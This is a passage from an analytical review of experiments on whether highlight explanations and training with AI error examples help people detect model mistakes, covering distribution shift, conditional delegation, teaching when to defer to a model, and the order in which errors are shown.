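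People who know a task probably depend less on the model, mainly because they can compare its prediction with their own answer. But neither the task comparisons nor the expert comparisons establish that this knowledge makes highlights more useful for catching errors. On the familiar text tasks, highlights did not improve accuracy even though people could understand every word. This result is compatible with the argument that task knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for catching errors. However, it means familiarity is a poor predictor of whether highlights will help.

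A direct test would give experts and novices the same texts, with and without highlights, and report A and O separately for all four groups. It would need many model errors. With 80 people per group, 20 texts each and a model that is wrong on six of them, each group would make 480 judgements about wrong predictions. If O were near 50%, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 13 points between experts and novices in how much highlights change overreliance, by the same arithmetic as for the 2019 experiment. If the model were wrong only 13% of the time, as it was on the hotel reviews, the difference would have to be about 19 points for them to detect it reliably.

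## Test items unlike the model's training data

Most experiments on highlights include few model errors, which makes it hard to compare how well people catch them. One reason is that the test items come from the same source as the training data, where the model does best. Models usually make more mistakes on items from other sources. Using such items gives people more errors to catch, but people also gain less from following the model, and the word patterns behind the highlights may no longer hold.

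### Distribution shift and the random split

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later classifies. Items like the training data are called in-distribution, and items unlike it are called out-of-distribution.

A dataset of texts x with correct categories y has a distribution P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x). P(x) describes how common each kind of text is, and P(y | x) describes how likely each category is for a given text. Covariate shift is a change in P(x) alone. For example, if a model learns from long biographies and then has to sort short ones by profession, the mix of texts changes, but each text still describes the same profession. In other kinds of shift, P(y | x) changes as well. If writers of fake hotel reviews learned to avoid naming the city, a review that mentioned "Chicago" would become more likely to be genuine.

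Covariate shift can make a model less accurate even though the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Suppose the risk of missing a court date falls steeply between ages 18 and 25 and then levels off. A model trained only on defendants over 25 would learn that age hardly matters, so it would underestimate the risk for a 19-year-old.

A random split into training and test data hides such problems, because accidental patterns in the training data also appear in the test data. All the reviews in the 2019 hotel experiment were about the same 20 Chicago hotels, and all the fake ones came from online workers who had probably never visited them. The model's 87% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on reviews of hotels in Boston, or on fakes written by a hotel's own staff, who know the hotel first-hand.

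Liu and colleagues call this procedure a best-case scenario for the AI. The AI can perform much worse in real use. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) describe testing a version of their toxic-comment detection model in a Reddit community. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments.

Liu and colleagues expected people to be more useful on out-of-distribution items because they may notice when the model applies a pattern where it doesn't belong. For example, a reader could notice this on seeing "Chicago" highlighted in a review of a New York hotel. But *Feature salience* (2026) points out that feature-scoring methods describe a single trained model and are not meant to detect distribution shift. A highlight can reveal that a model recognises a kind of photograph by the photographer's watermark,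 but the user still has to know whether later photographs will carry the same watermark.

### How a less accurate model changes the results by itself

Distribution shift can change the results of an experiment even if people behave as before. In an invented example, people agree with 90% of a model's correct predictions (A = 0.9) and 70% of its wrong ones (O = 0.7), and they are right 65% of the time without help. The model is 85% accurate in-distribution and 65% accurate out-of-distribution. For a task with two classes, the accuracy formula gives the following results.

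| | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 85% | 65% |
| People alone | 65% | 65% |
| People with the model | 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 81% | 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 69% |
| Gain from assistance | +16 points | +4 points |
| Gap to the AI | −4 points | +4 points |

The gain from assistance falls by 12 points, and the gap to the AI rises by 8 points, from negative to positive. But A and O are the same in both columns, so assistance has not stopped working, and people have not become better at correcting the model.

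The two measures move in opposite directions because assisted accuracy falls when the model's accuracy falls, but by less. With these values of A and O, assisted accuracy equals 0.3 + 0.6a, where *a* is the model's accuracy. For every point the model loses, assisted people lose 0.6 points, so the gain shrinks by 0.6 and the gap to the AI rises by 0.4. In general, the gain changes by A + O − 1 per point of model accuracy, and the gap by A + O − 2. Since neither A nor O can exceed 1, a less accurate model improves the gap to the AI unless people follow every prediction.

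The same people can therefore reach complementary performance with one model but not with another, even if they are equally good at spotting both models' errors. In this example, they beat the model if its accuracy is below 75%, and they beat their own unaided accuracy if the model's accuracy is above about 58%. They reach complementary performance when the model's accuracy is between those two values.

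Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* when they gave people help only on items where the AI had low confidence. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. The improvement came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions rather than overriding wrong ones.

### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

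The main experiment on highlights and distribution shift is the 2021 study by Liu and colleagues. They created the shift by splitting each of three datasets by one attribute and training the model on only one side of the split.

| Dataset | What people predicted | Size | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial | 40,551 defendants | Aged 25 or over | Under 25 |
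| COMPAS | Whether a defendant would reoffend within two years | 7,214 defendants | Aged 26 or over | Under 26 |
| Biographies | Psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor | 205,360 biographies | 281 characters or more | Under 281 characters |

Liu and colleagues wanted to split the data by an attribute that made sense to people, had a fairly smooth distribution, and affected the model. They tried gender, but the model's accuracy differed by only 1 point between the two sides of the split in ICPSR and 3 points in the biographies. They then chose the cut-offs with the largest fall in the model's accuracy. When they sampled 180 items of each kind for the experiment, they picked the most extreme of five random samples. The falls of about 10 points for defendants and 7 for biographies therefore don't show how much accuracy a model would typically lose in practice.

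The models were linear SVMs, trained on 70% of the in-distribution data. Participants came from Mechanical Turk and went through a short training phase before judging ten random items of each kind. Each of the six conditions had 216 people per task, or 1,296 people for each dataset. The conditions combined different kinds of training and real-time assistance:

| Training | Real-time assistance |
|---|---|
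| Two examples without AI | None |
| Static | None |
| Static | Static |
| Interactive | None |
| Interactive | Static |
| Interactive | Interactive |

Static assistance showed the predicted label and signed highlights, in pink and blue, on all seven facts about a defendant or on the ten most important words of a biography. The interactive version also let people change the input, for example by making a defendant older with a slider or deleting words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. It also showed the model's weight for each fact or word.

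Everyone with static or interactive training saw five or six examples, chosen with SP-LIME. After each one, they took a quiz on which of two features counted towards the prediction and which counted against it. In Liu and colleagues' sample screen for biographies, the correct answer is that "she" counts towards "teacher", so participants had to learn the model's gender bias to continue.

### Accuracy on the two kinds of item

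The next table compares the model with people who had no AI, on the same items, in per cent. Differences are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Items | Model alone | People alone | People minus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | In-distribution | 68.4 | 60.9 | −7.5 |
| ICPSR | Out-of-distribution | 55.0 | 55.9 | +0.9 |
| COMPAS | In-distribution | 65.5 | 60.0 | −5.5 |
| COMPAS | Out-of-distribution | 56.1 | 54.5 | −1.6 |
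| Biographies | In-distribution | 84.1 | 63.5 | −20.6 |
| Biographies | Out-of-distribution | 76.6 | 68.4 | −8.2 |

On in-distribution items, all the groups did significantly worse than the model in all three tasks. On out-of-distribution items, they still did significantly worse on biographies but roughly matched the model on the two defendant tasks, ICPSR and COMPAS. Four of the six groups scored slightly above the model in ICPSR and one did in COMPAS, but none of these differences was significant, so distribution shift alone did not produce complementary performance.

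Liu and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy gap between people and the AI was smaller out-of-distribution in nearly every condition, and they take this as a sign that people have more to contribute there. However, the table shows that the gap also narrowed for people who never saw the AI, by 8.4 points in ICPSR, 3.9 in COMPAS and 12.4 in the biographies. A smaller gap therefore doesn't show that people made better use of highlights or predictions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it could come from the fall in the model's accuracy, so they also looked at how often people agreed with the AI.

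### What the agreement rates show

In both recidivism tasks, people tended to agree with the model about 10 percentage points less often on out-of-distribution cases. Agreement with wrong predictions fell significantly in every ICPSR condition and in three of the six COMPAS conditions. Liu and colleagues suggest that people seem to recognise that the model is more likely to be wrong about younger defendants, and can identify its mistakes more accurately.

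But half of the conditions had no real-time assistance, so people in those groups couldn't see the model's predictions, let alone reject them. For someone deciding alone, "agreement with a wrong prediction" means making the same mistake as the model. This agreement fell in all three of these groups in ICPSR. In COMPAS it fell significantly in three groups, two of which had no real-time assistance. At least part of the change must therefore come from the items, because people were less likely to share the model's mistakes when the defendants were younger.

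The in-distribution figures for ICPSR suggest why. If unaided people agreed equally often with the model's right and wrong predictions, they would have to agree with about 80% of them to reach their accuracy of 60.9% ((0.609 − 0.316) / 0.368). They could agree that often without seeing the model only if they used much the same evidence. In pilot interviews, participants paid most attention to a defendant's earlier failures to appear in court, convictions, arrests and type of offence. The first three also correlate most strongly with the outcome. If people and the model rely on the same facts, they would tend to be wrong about the same defendants, such as someone with many arrests who still turned up for trial.

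A better test of reliance is whether seeing predictions makes people agree with the wrong ones more often. This happened out-of-distribution too. In ICPSR, all three groups with real-time assistance agreed with wrong predictions about younger defendants significantly more often than the control group did.

The pattern was different for the biographies, where people agreed with the model slightly more often out-of-distribution, usually by less than 2 points. Agreement with correct predictions was significantly higher in five of the six conditions, while agreement with wrong ones mostly stayed the same. Liu and colleagues suggest that long biographies made people more confident in their own answers, so they rejected more of the model's correct predictions.

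The difference also appeared in all three groups that saw no predictions and so had nothing to reject. In these groups, agreeing with a correct prediction means giving the right answer. A simpler explanation is that people found the short biographies easier, since their unaided accuracy was 4.9 points higher on them. Confidence may still have contributed to the difference in the groups that saw predictions, but the agreement rates don't establish this.

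With five professions, reducing overreliance also raises accuracy less, because people who reject a wrong prediction can still choose another wrong profession. The two-class formula therefore gives only an upper limit. Suppose a model is 76.6% accurate, and people agree with 85% of its correct predictions and 50% of its wrong ones. The formula gives them an accuracy of at most 76.8%, just above the model's own. If only half of the people who reject a wrong prediction pick the right profession, their accuracy is 71.0%.

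### Training and interactive explanations

Training without later assistance did not significantly raise accuracy in any of the three tasks. In the 2020 hotel-review experiment, by contrast, some tutorials helped people who then worked alone. The training was shorter here because people in an early trial complained that ten examples took too long. The control group also practised on two examples, whereas the hotel-review control group had no training.

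Interactive explanations neither improved accuracy nor reduced overreliance compared with static assistance. In ICPSR, the group with interactive explanations throughout had the highest overreliance, but it did not differ significantly from the fully static group. In both recidivism tasks, people with interactive real-time assistance were significantly more likely to call it useful. They also spent longer on the experiment, a median of about 12 minutes compared with 7 for the static versions.

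Pilot interviews with 15 students give some idea of what went wrong. Some participants barely used the controls, while others played with them at length. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Changing an input shows what the model would predict for a different defendant, but not whether its prediction for the real one is right.

In the interviews, people also rejected predictions because an explanation contradicted their intuitions. The ICPSR model treated a violent offence as evidence that a defendant would obey the terms of release, which one participant thought was backwards. The pattern may be real, and Liu and colleagues suggest that people accused of serious crimes may be more careful because they have more to lose. But participants found it hard to think of a reason for it.

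After the main experiment, participants named the three facts that had influenced them most. In ICPSR, people with interactive explanations chose age and type of offence more often than people with static ones, and previous convictions less often. In COMPAS, they chose race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues worry that interaction may reinforce existing biases, though they call this analysis exploratory. Race was among the three facts most correlated with reoffending in the COMPAS data, so choosing it could also mean that people had learned this correlation.

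### Do the benefits of assistance disappear under shift?

The biography results do not support the idea that highlights help only in-distribution, where the model's patterns hold. In-distribution, all three groups with real-time assistance were significantly more accurate than all three groups without it. Out-of-distribution, this held for eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was between the control group and people who had interactive training followed by static assistance, but one comparison losing significance is not good evidence that the benefit disappeared.

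The benefit of assistance probably shrank on short biographies. Unaided people were 4.9 points more accurate on short biographies than on long ones, but assisted people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. If assisted accuracy was the same on both, the gain from assistance was 4.9 points smaller on the short ones. The formula would predict a decrease, because the model's lead over unaided people fell from 20.6 points to 8.2.

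In the recidivism tasks, assistance produced no significant gain even in-distribution, so there was no clear gain for distribution shift to reduce. There was also little room for improvement, since people would have gained only 7.5 points in ICPSR and 5.5 in COMPAS by following every prediction. Half of that gain would have been less than 4 points. With 216 people and ten items each, the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 1.5 points, so the experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least 4.2 points, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. Out-of-distribution, people would have lost 0.9 points in ICPSR and gained 1.6 in COMPAS by following the model. Assistance could have made a substantial difference there only if it had helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, and there is no sign that it did.

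None of these results isolates the effect of highlights, because the highlights always appeared with the predicted label. The gain on biographies could come entirely from the label. To separate the two, an experiment needs a group that sees only predictions. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) included such a group in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, in which 4,302 people classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal. They report that explanations improved performance. Repeating their three-group design with both in-distribution and out-of-distribution texts would show whether distribution shift changes what explanations add to predictions.

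Text length may also change how highlights work, independently of the model's errors. A 280-character biography has only about 47 words, so highlighting ten of them marks at least a fifth of the text, and some of those words are bound to be weak evidence. Highlighting the top ten words is much more selective in a long biography.

It is also unclear how much of the model's loss of accuracy came from distribution shift. Unaided people did about 5 points worse on younger defendants in both datasets, so these cases may be harder to predict. A short biography also gives a bag-of-words model fewer words to count, whatever data it was trained on. Researchers could check this by training a second model on the out-of-distribution side and testing both models on the same items. If the second model did no better, the loss would be due to harder items rather than shift.

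Another approach is to change the AI instead of the items. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, the quality of an AI's advice dropped partway through a series of decisions. The share of good final choices fell from 69.6% to 20.8% in the first five trials after the drop, then recovered only partly, to 32.8%, in the next five as the bad advice continued. People's first answers, given before they saw the advice, showed no comparable change, so the decline came from following the advice. The experiment did not test highlights, but it shows that people can keep following an AI well after it becomes unreliable.

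Even accurate measurements of how people and a model perform together may not carry over to new material. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested formulas that combined human and AI forecasts, fitting them on all topics but one and applying them to the remaining topic. Accuracy got worse on some topics but not on others. On one group of questions about prices, the formula fitted on other topics did better than one fitted on the same topic, perhaps because it had more data. The relationship between human and AI judgements changed with the topic in ways that were hard to predict. A and O, which the worked example held constant, could change in the same way.

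### Choosing in advance when to trust the model

People can decide beforehand where a model is reliable instead of judging every prediction. Lai, Carton and colleagues call this conditional delegation and tested it on detecting toxic comments. Participants wrote rules that were each a single keyword. The system reported a comment if it contained one of the keywords and the model predicted that it was toxic. In the manual version, which resembles a tool that Reddit moderators already use, the system reported every comment with a keyword, regardless of the model's prediction.

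The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that are toxic. Suppose an insult appears in 1,000 comments, of which 500 are toxic. Reporting all 1,000 gives a precision of 50%. If the model flags 450 of the 1,000 and 360 of those are toxic, delegating to the model gives a precision of 80%.

Lai, Carton and colleagues trained a model on 70,000 comments from Wikipedia and tested it on other Wikipedia comments and on 22,000 comments from Reddit. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of toxic comments found, fell from about 0.8 on Wikipedia to 0.6 on Reddit. Even among the Reddit comments to which the model gave a toxicity score of at least 0.93, only 58% were toxic.

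The 240 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, worked with either Wikipedia or Reddit comments, with 30 people in each of four conditions per dataset. They could search for a word and read the comments that contained it. One group worked manually. A second saw the model's predictions, a third also saw highlights on comments the model classified as toxic, and a fourth also had a list of the 15 words the model used most often on that dataset. Because the second group saw predictions without highlights, this experiment avoids one of the main problems in the study by Liu and colleagues.

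People's rules made the model significantly more precise on both datasets. On Wikipedia, all three groups that used the model did better than the manual group, so people and the model together outperformed either alone. On Reddit, the groups that used the model did no better than the manual group, because the improvement from their rules didn't make up for the model's lower accuracy there.

Explanations did not significantly improve precision on either dataset. On Reddit, the word list seems to have lowered it. When Lai, Carton and colleagues pooled all the comments reported under each person's rules, the group with the list had significantly lower precision than the manual group (p = 0.004) and the group that saw only predictions (p = 0.028). However, people with the list wrote significantly more rules per minute than people who saw only predictions.

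Lai, Carton and colleagues think that people copied words from the list without checking them carefully. Most of the 15 words made good rules on Wikipedia, but only six of the 15 on the Reddit list were more precise than the model working alone. Their main example is a common swear word, which usually signals an attack on Wikipedia but often appears in harmless comments on Reddit. On Reddit, 58.6% of people with the list chose that word, the same share as among people who saw only predictions, so it can't explain the whole effect. Other listed words may have done more harm, such as "idiot", which was among the ten most popular rules only in the group with the list.

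This comparison shares some weaknesses with the one between older and younger defendants. The model works better on Wikipedia than on Reddit, but people also talk differently on the two sites, and participants may have known one better than the other. Lai, Carton and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found a significant interaction between the dataset and the four conditions, but because this test included the manual group, the interaction could reflect the model's lower accuracy on Reddit instead of a change in the effect of explanations. With 30 people per group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from highlights.

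The highlights failed to help even though they described the model accurately. One part of the model picked out the important words, and a second part made the prediction from those words alone. Other research, such as *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026), tries to make explanations more faithful to a model when its data change, though that paper involved no human participants. On Reddit, the word list correctly showed which words the model used most, but people needed to know which of those words still signalled a toxic comment, and for that they had to read the comments.

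## Training with examples of the model's mistakes

The people who wrote rules for the toxic-comment model had to find out for themselves where it worked. A tutorial could instead show them error examples, which are training items that the model gets wrong. The 2020 hotel-review tutorials did not include any error examples.

### What an example can teach

In a hypothetical example, a guest writes a genuine review of a New York hotel and says it was quieter than a hotel in Chicago. The model labels the review fake because of the word "Chicago". A person could learn three different lessons from this mistake.

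| Lesson | In this case | What the person has to see |
|---|---|---|
| How the task works | Real guests sometimes name another city as a comparison | The correct answer |
| How the model reasons | The model counts "Chicago" towards "fake" | The prediction and the highlights |
| Where the model fails | The model is unreliable on hotels outside Chicago | The correct answer and the prediction, for several reviews |

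Correctly classified examples can teach people how the task works and how the model reasons, but not where the model fails. If a designer picks ten reviews because the model got them right, people see ten correct predictions whether the model struggles with New York hotels, struggles with short reviews or has no particular weakness. If the designer picks ten reviews at random and the model gets them all right, people learn slightly more, because they see that the model can handle reviews like those, but they still don't learn where it fails.

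A model with 86.3% accuracy misclassifies on average only 1.4 of every ten randomly selected reviews, so a designer who wants more errors in a tutorial has to add them deliberately. However, if half the examples are errors, people may conclude that the model is wrong half the time, unless the tutorial also includes the model's real accuracy.

People also can't tell from a single error when else to distrust the model. Someone who sees the New York review could distrust the model on other cities, on comparisons between hotels, or whenever it highlights "Chicago".

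### Choosing examples that people can generalise from

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) models a person who first decides whether to let the AI answer, and otherwise answers alone. To decide, the person recalls training examples that resemble the new case. An example counts only if its similarity to the new case exceeds that example's threshold. The person adds up the similarities of the examples supporting each option and chooses the option with the larger total. If no example is similar enough, the person relies on what they believed before the training.

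Suppose a new question is about Brazilian orchids. The numbers are invented.

| Remembered question | Lesson | Similarity | Threshold | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden flowers | Answer it yourself | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
| South American rivers | Let the AI answer | 0.5 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Football | Let the AI answer | 0.1 | 0.4 | No |

The person answers alone because 0.8 is greater than 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9 for the flower example, they would have applied its lesson too narrowly and let the AI answer. A tutorial therefore has to teach the threshold as well as the example.

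The selection algorithm works as follows:

1. For each question in a labelled collection, it compares the person's expected error with the AI's and marks which of them should answer.
2. For each possible pair of example and threshold, it predicts how many errors the person would make after learning that pair.
3. It adds the pair that reduces the predicted errors most, and repeats this until the tutorial is full.

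The strictest version allows a threshold only if every question within range has the same mark. For this version, Mozannar and colleagues prove that the greedy method achieves at least 63% of the best possible set's error reduction. SP-LIME has the same kind of guarantee but does not take the model's errors into account.

To teach well, the algorithm needs information about the person's ability. In one simulation, people were more accurate than the AI but relied on it too much. Before teaching, they scored 16.7 points below someone who always knew whether to use the AI. Thirty examples reduced the gap to 6.4 points when the algorithm had full information, but only to 13.5 without information about which questions people could answer. With no information about the person, and some noise in how they learned, the gap was still 15.1 points.

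### The question-answering experiment

The main experiment used questions about pairs of Wikipedia passages. Mozannar and colleagues examined a leading question-answering model and found only a few small areas where it tended to fail. They therefore invented an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Such a regular pattern of errors is easier to teach than most real ones.

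The experiment had 150 participants from Mechanical Turk, 50 per group. One group answered nine questions chosen by the algorithm. After each, they learned whether they and the AI had been right, then saw two contrasting questions, one similar enough for the lesson to apply and one not. These came with LIME highlights and a list of the ten most heavily weighted words in that area. Participants then wrote a rule in their own words, for example that the AI was bad at chemistry and flowers. A second group saw 18 examples chosen with LIME, answered nine of them, and wrote rules without the contrasting questions or word lists. The third group received no teaching.

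Everyone then faced 15 new questions, seven of which the AI could answer. The trained groups could answer each question themselves or press a button to let the AI answer it, but they didn't see the AI's answer or any highlights. The untrained group saw the AI's answer before deciding. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

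| Group | Overall | On questions left to the AI | On questions they answered | Share left to the AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 48.9 |
| Examples chosen with LIME | 52.9 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 45.4 |
| Examples chosen by the new algorithm | 58.2 | 50.7 | 67.6 | 55.2 |
| – those who drew the right lesson | 62.8 | 53.4 | 73.9 | 53.3 |
| – those who did not | 53.5 | 50.0 | 60.6 | 58.9 |

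The AI alone would have scored 46.7. People who trained with the new algorithm did about as well as the untrained group, who had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. Of those trained with the new algorithm, 25 of 50 wrote rules that correctly named the topics on which the AI was good or bad, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group (p = 0.02). Participants were assigned to groups at random, so this is fairly good evidence that the new tutorial taught more people where the AI fails.

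It is less clear whether knowing this improved their decisions. People who drew the right lesson scored 9 points higher overall than people who didn't (p = 0.01), but they weren't assigned to draw it, and careful readers may both write better rules and answer more questions correctly. This seems to have happened, because most of the difference came from questions that people answered themselves. On the questions they left to the AI, people who drew the right lesson scored 53.4, not far above the 46.7 expected if they had chosen those questions at random.

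A rough calculation from these averages gives the equivalents of A and O, the rates of relying on the AI when it is right and when it is wrong. People with the right lesson relied on the AI for about 61% of the questions it could answer and 47% of those it couldn't, compared with 63% and 55% for the others. The right lesson may have reduced overreliance a little, but following it exactly would have produced rates of 100% and 0%. Mozannar and colleagues note that people often did not follow their own rules, even though the rules stayed on the screen.

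### Describing strengths and weaknesses in words

Only half of the participants had worked out the lesson, so in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave people the lesson in writing. Their program places similar items close together on a numerical map, then searches for regions where people would do better if they changed their habit of using or ignoring the AI.

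A language model describes each region using 15 items from inside it and five from outside. The program then finds the outside item that best fits the description and the inside item that fits it worst, and prompts the model for a better description that accounts for both. In a test on photographs that all contained an apple, the method produced the description "fruit" without outside examples and "apple" with them.

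In each lesson, the person tries one item from a region and learns whether they and the AI were right. They then see the region's description, how accurate people and the AI are there, more examples, and advice to use or ignore the AI in that region. The lessons cover both the AI's strengths and its weaknesses. All participants, including those without lessons, saw a card with the overall accuracy of the AI and of people working alone.

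In one task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark with help from GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
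| After the lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| After the lessons, with advice on each item | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Advice on each item, no lessons | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| After simpler lessons without descriptions | 80.4 | – |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). They also made people use the AI's answer more often, in 25.5% of cases instead of 16.5%, so learning about a model's mistakes doesn't have to reduce reliance on it.

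The simpler lessons, which used regions from an older method and gave people only an example and feedback, produced no significant gain. Mozannar and colleagues therefore credit the improvement to the regions their program found. But the results of the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the experiment doesn't show that the descriptions or the new regions mattered.

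The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. The AI was 20 points more accurate than people, and everyone saw its one-sentence explanation of each answer. Mozannar and colleagues note that these explanations often contained signs of uncertainty, such as a statement that the question lacked necessary information. Participants may therefore have had enough warning without the lessons.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. In its preregistered experiment with 308 people, explanations from a language model increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. People see such cues while using the model and need no earlier training to respond to them.

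### Teaching the failures of language models

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons on exam questions failed. They first asked whether there was any pattern to teach, using two measures for a group of questions:

coverage = errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

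Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a test. On linear equations, it gets 20 questions wrong and 40 right. This group has a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of 0.5. Stringham and colleagues considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least a third of the group's questions wrong.

For GPT-3.5, such groups included all five mathematics subjects in MMLU and two health subjects, which contained 36.7% of its errors on health questions. On a separate set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, with 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a more capable model from 2024, had only one, with 11.2%. Lessons written for one model may therefore be of little use for its successor, and both models are now well out of date.

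Stringham and colleagues next tested whether programs could find these known patterns. A language model came close in some cases when they simply gave it all the wrong answers and asked what those answers had in common. The 2023 method did not recover the patterns accurately, which could explain why its lessons failed. But this explanation is uncertain, because the 2023 experiment gave the program the subject of each exam question, which should have made patterns by subject easier to find.

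They also argue that accuracy is the wrong measure, because a person may realise that the model is probably wrong without knowing the right answer. When Stringham and colleagues instead asked people to predict whether the model would succeed, teaching helped.

Their threshold for groups worth teaching has a related problem, which is that people could learn a model's weaknesses perfectly and become less accurate by acting on them. Ignoring the model on a group of questions helps only if the person is more accurate than the model on that group. With an error ratio of 0.5, the model is still right two times in three, while unaided people answered 52.8% of the 2023 exam questions correctly. If they did equally well within the group, ignoring the model would make them about 14 percentage points less accurate than following it. The error ratio would have to exceed 0.89 (0.472 / 0.528) before ignoring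 the model helped.

### Debugging a model that detects fake reviews

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested the effect of showing people examples of an AI's mistakes, using fake hotel reviews with highlighted words. Bharos's 2022 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, also titled *To Err Is AI!*, describes the same experiment. The AI was a BERT model, and the ten highlighted words in each review came from LIME.

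The 234 participants read the 2020 tutorials' guidelines on fake reviews and then judged two batches of ten reviews. For each review, they first answered without the AI's help, then saw its label and highlights, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on eight of the ten reviews in each batch, but nobody told participants this.

Between the batches, 57 people in a control group judged eight more reviews without feedback. The other 177 debugged the AI on eight reviews, four of which it had got wrong. They decided whether the AI's label was correct and changed the colours of any highlights that seemed wrong, then saw the correct label and the changes they had missed. The researchers had prepared the "right" colours by hand, following the guidelines.

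Accuracy fell significantly after debugging, from 67% to 63%, although He and colleagues had expected debugging to help people judge when to rely on the AI. Agreement with the AI fell from 68% to 66%, which was not significant. When people's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 38% of the time before debugging and 30% afterwards. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64% of the time before and 61% afterwards.

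Because the task has two classes, A and O can be calculated from accuracy and overall agreement. After debugging, agreement with correct advice fell from about 72% to 68%, and agreement with wrong advice went from about 53% to 58%. Rounding in the published figures could change each of these percentages by up to 2.5 points. People therefore rejected more correct advice after debugging, with no sign that they rejected more wrong advice.

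Debugging may not have caused the decline. The control group and the three groups that debugged the reviews in different orders did not differ significantly in how much their reliance changed. Participants spent an average of 51 minutes on a study that the researchers had expected to take 30, so tiredness could have lowered accuracy in the second batch. He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses made people underestimate it. But across all four groups, participants already estimated after the first batch that the AI had been right on only 5.8 of ten reviews, and they gave the same estimate after the second.

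The exercise also gave people little help in learning where the model fails. Half the reviews had highlights that would help a reader find the right answer, but the AI was right just as often on the other half. Participants could learn that labels and highlights are sometimes wrong, but not how to spot a wrong label from poor highlights. The exercise also did not describe the kinds of review the model gets wrong. The traffic-light lessons, by contrast, told people how accurate the AI was overall and where to use or ignore it.

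### Highlights and predictions in these experiments

None of the training experiments compared people who had highlights with people who didn't.

| Experiment | Explanation during training | What people saw while deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues, 2022 | LIME highlights | No prediction or highlights |
| Mozannar and colleagues, 2023, traffic lights | Box around the light, confidence score | Prediction, box and confidence score |
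| Mozannar and colleagues, 2023, exam questions | One-sentence explanation | Prediction and explanation |
| He and colleagues, 2024 | LIME highlights that people corrected | Prediction and LIME highlights |

The 2022 experiment shows that many people can learn which topics an AI is bad at from a tutorial that includes highlights. It can't show whether the highlights helped, because both trained groups saw them. The 2023 gain on traffic lights was for predictions shown with boxes and confidence scores, not highlighted words. Only the Delft experiment tested error examples when people also saw highlighted words while making decisions, and it found no benefit.

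Examples of the model's mistakes could be particularly useful for people who work with highlights, because seeing "Chicago" highlighted in a misclassified New York review can teach them when to distrust that word. To test this, researchers would need to train some people only on examples the model classified correctly and others on a mixture that includes errors, then give highlights to half of each group. They would also have to tell everyone the model's accuracy, so that seeing errors in training didn't lower people's opinion of the model in general.

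### Whether errors should come first

A designer who includes errors also has to decide when to show them. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) studied this with 111 people. About half had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and the rest knew little about the subject. Everyone reviewed 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a species label and a map of the image regions that explained it. The labels supposedly came from a classifier, but an entomologist had written them and drawn the maps.

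The labels were right in 19 cases and wrong in 21. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs, but never learned which labels were right.

Experts who saw the errors first trusted the system significantly less on average than any other group. Their trust rose only slightly when the labels became correct, and one wrote that the earlier mistakes had been "too scandalous". Experts who saw correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. Order made no significant difference for novices, who greatly overestimated the system's accuracy either way.

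The novices probably didn't react because they couldn't recognise the errors. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices who recognised them might behave like the experts. A tutorial that marks each error would show novices where the errors are, so they might also form a lasting bad impression if the errors came first. But the study measured trust and estimates of accuracy, not decisions, so it doesn't show whether the experts' distrust would have made their decisions worse.

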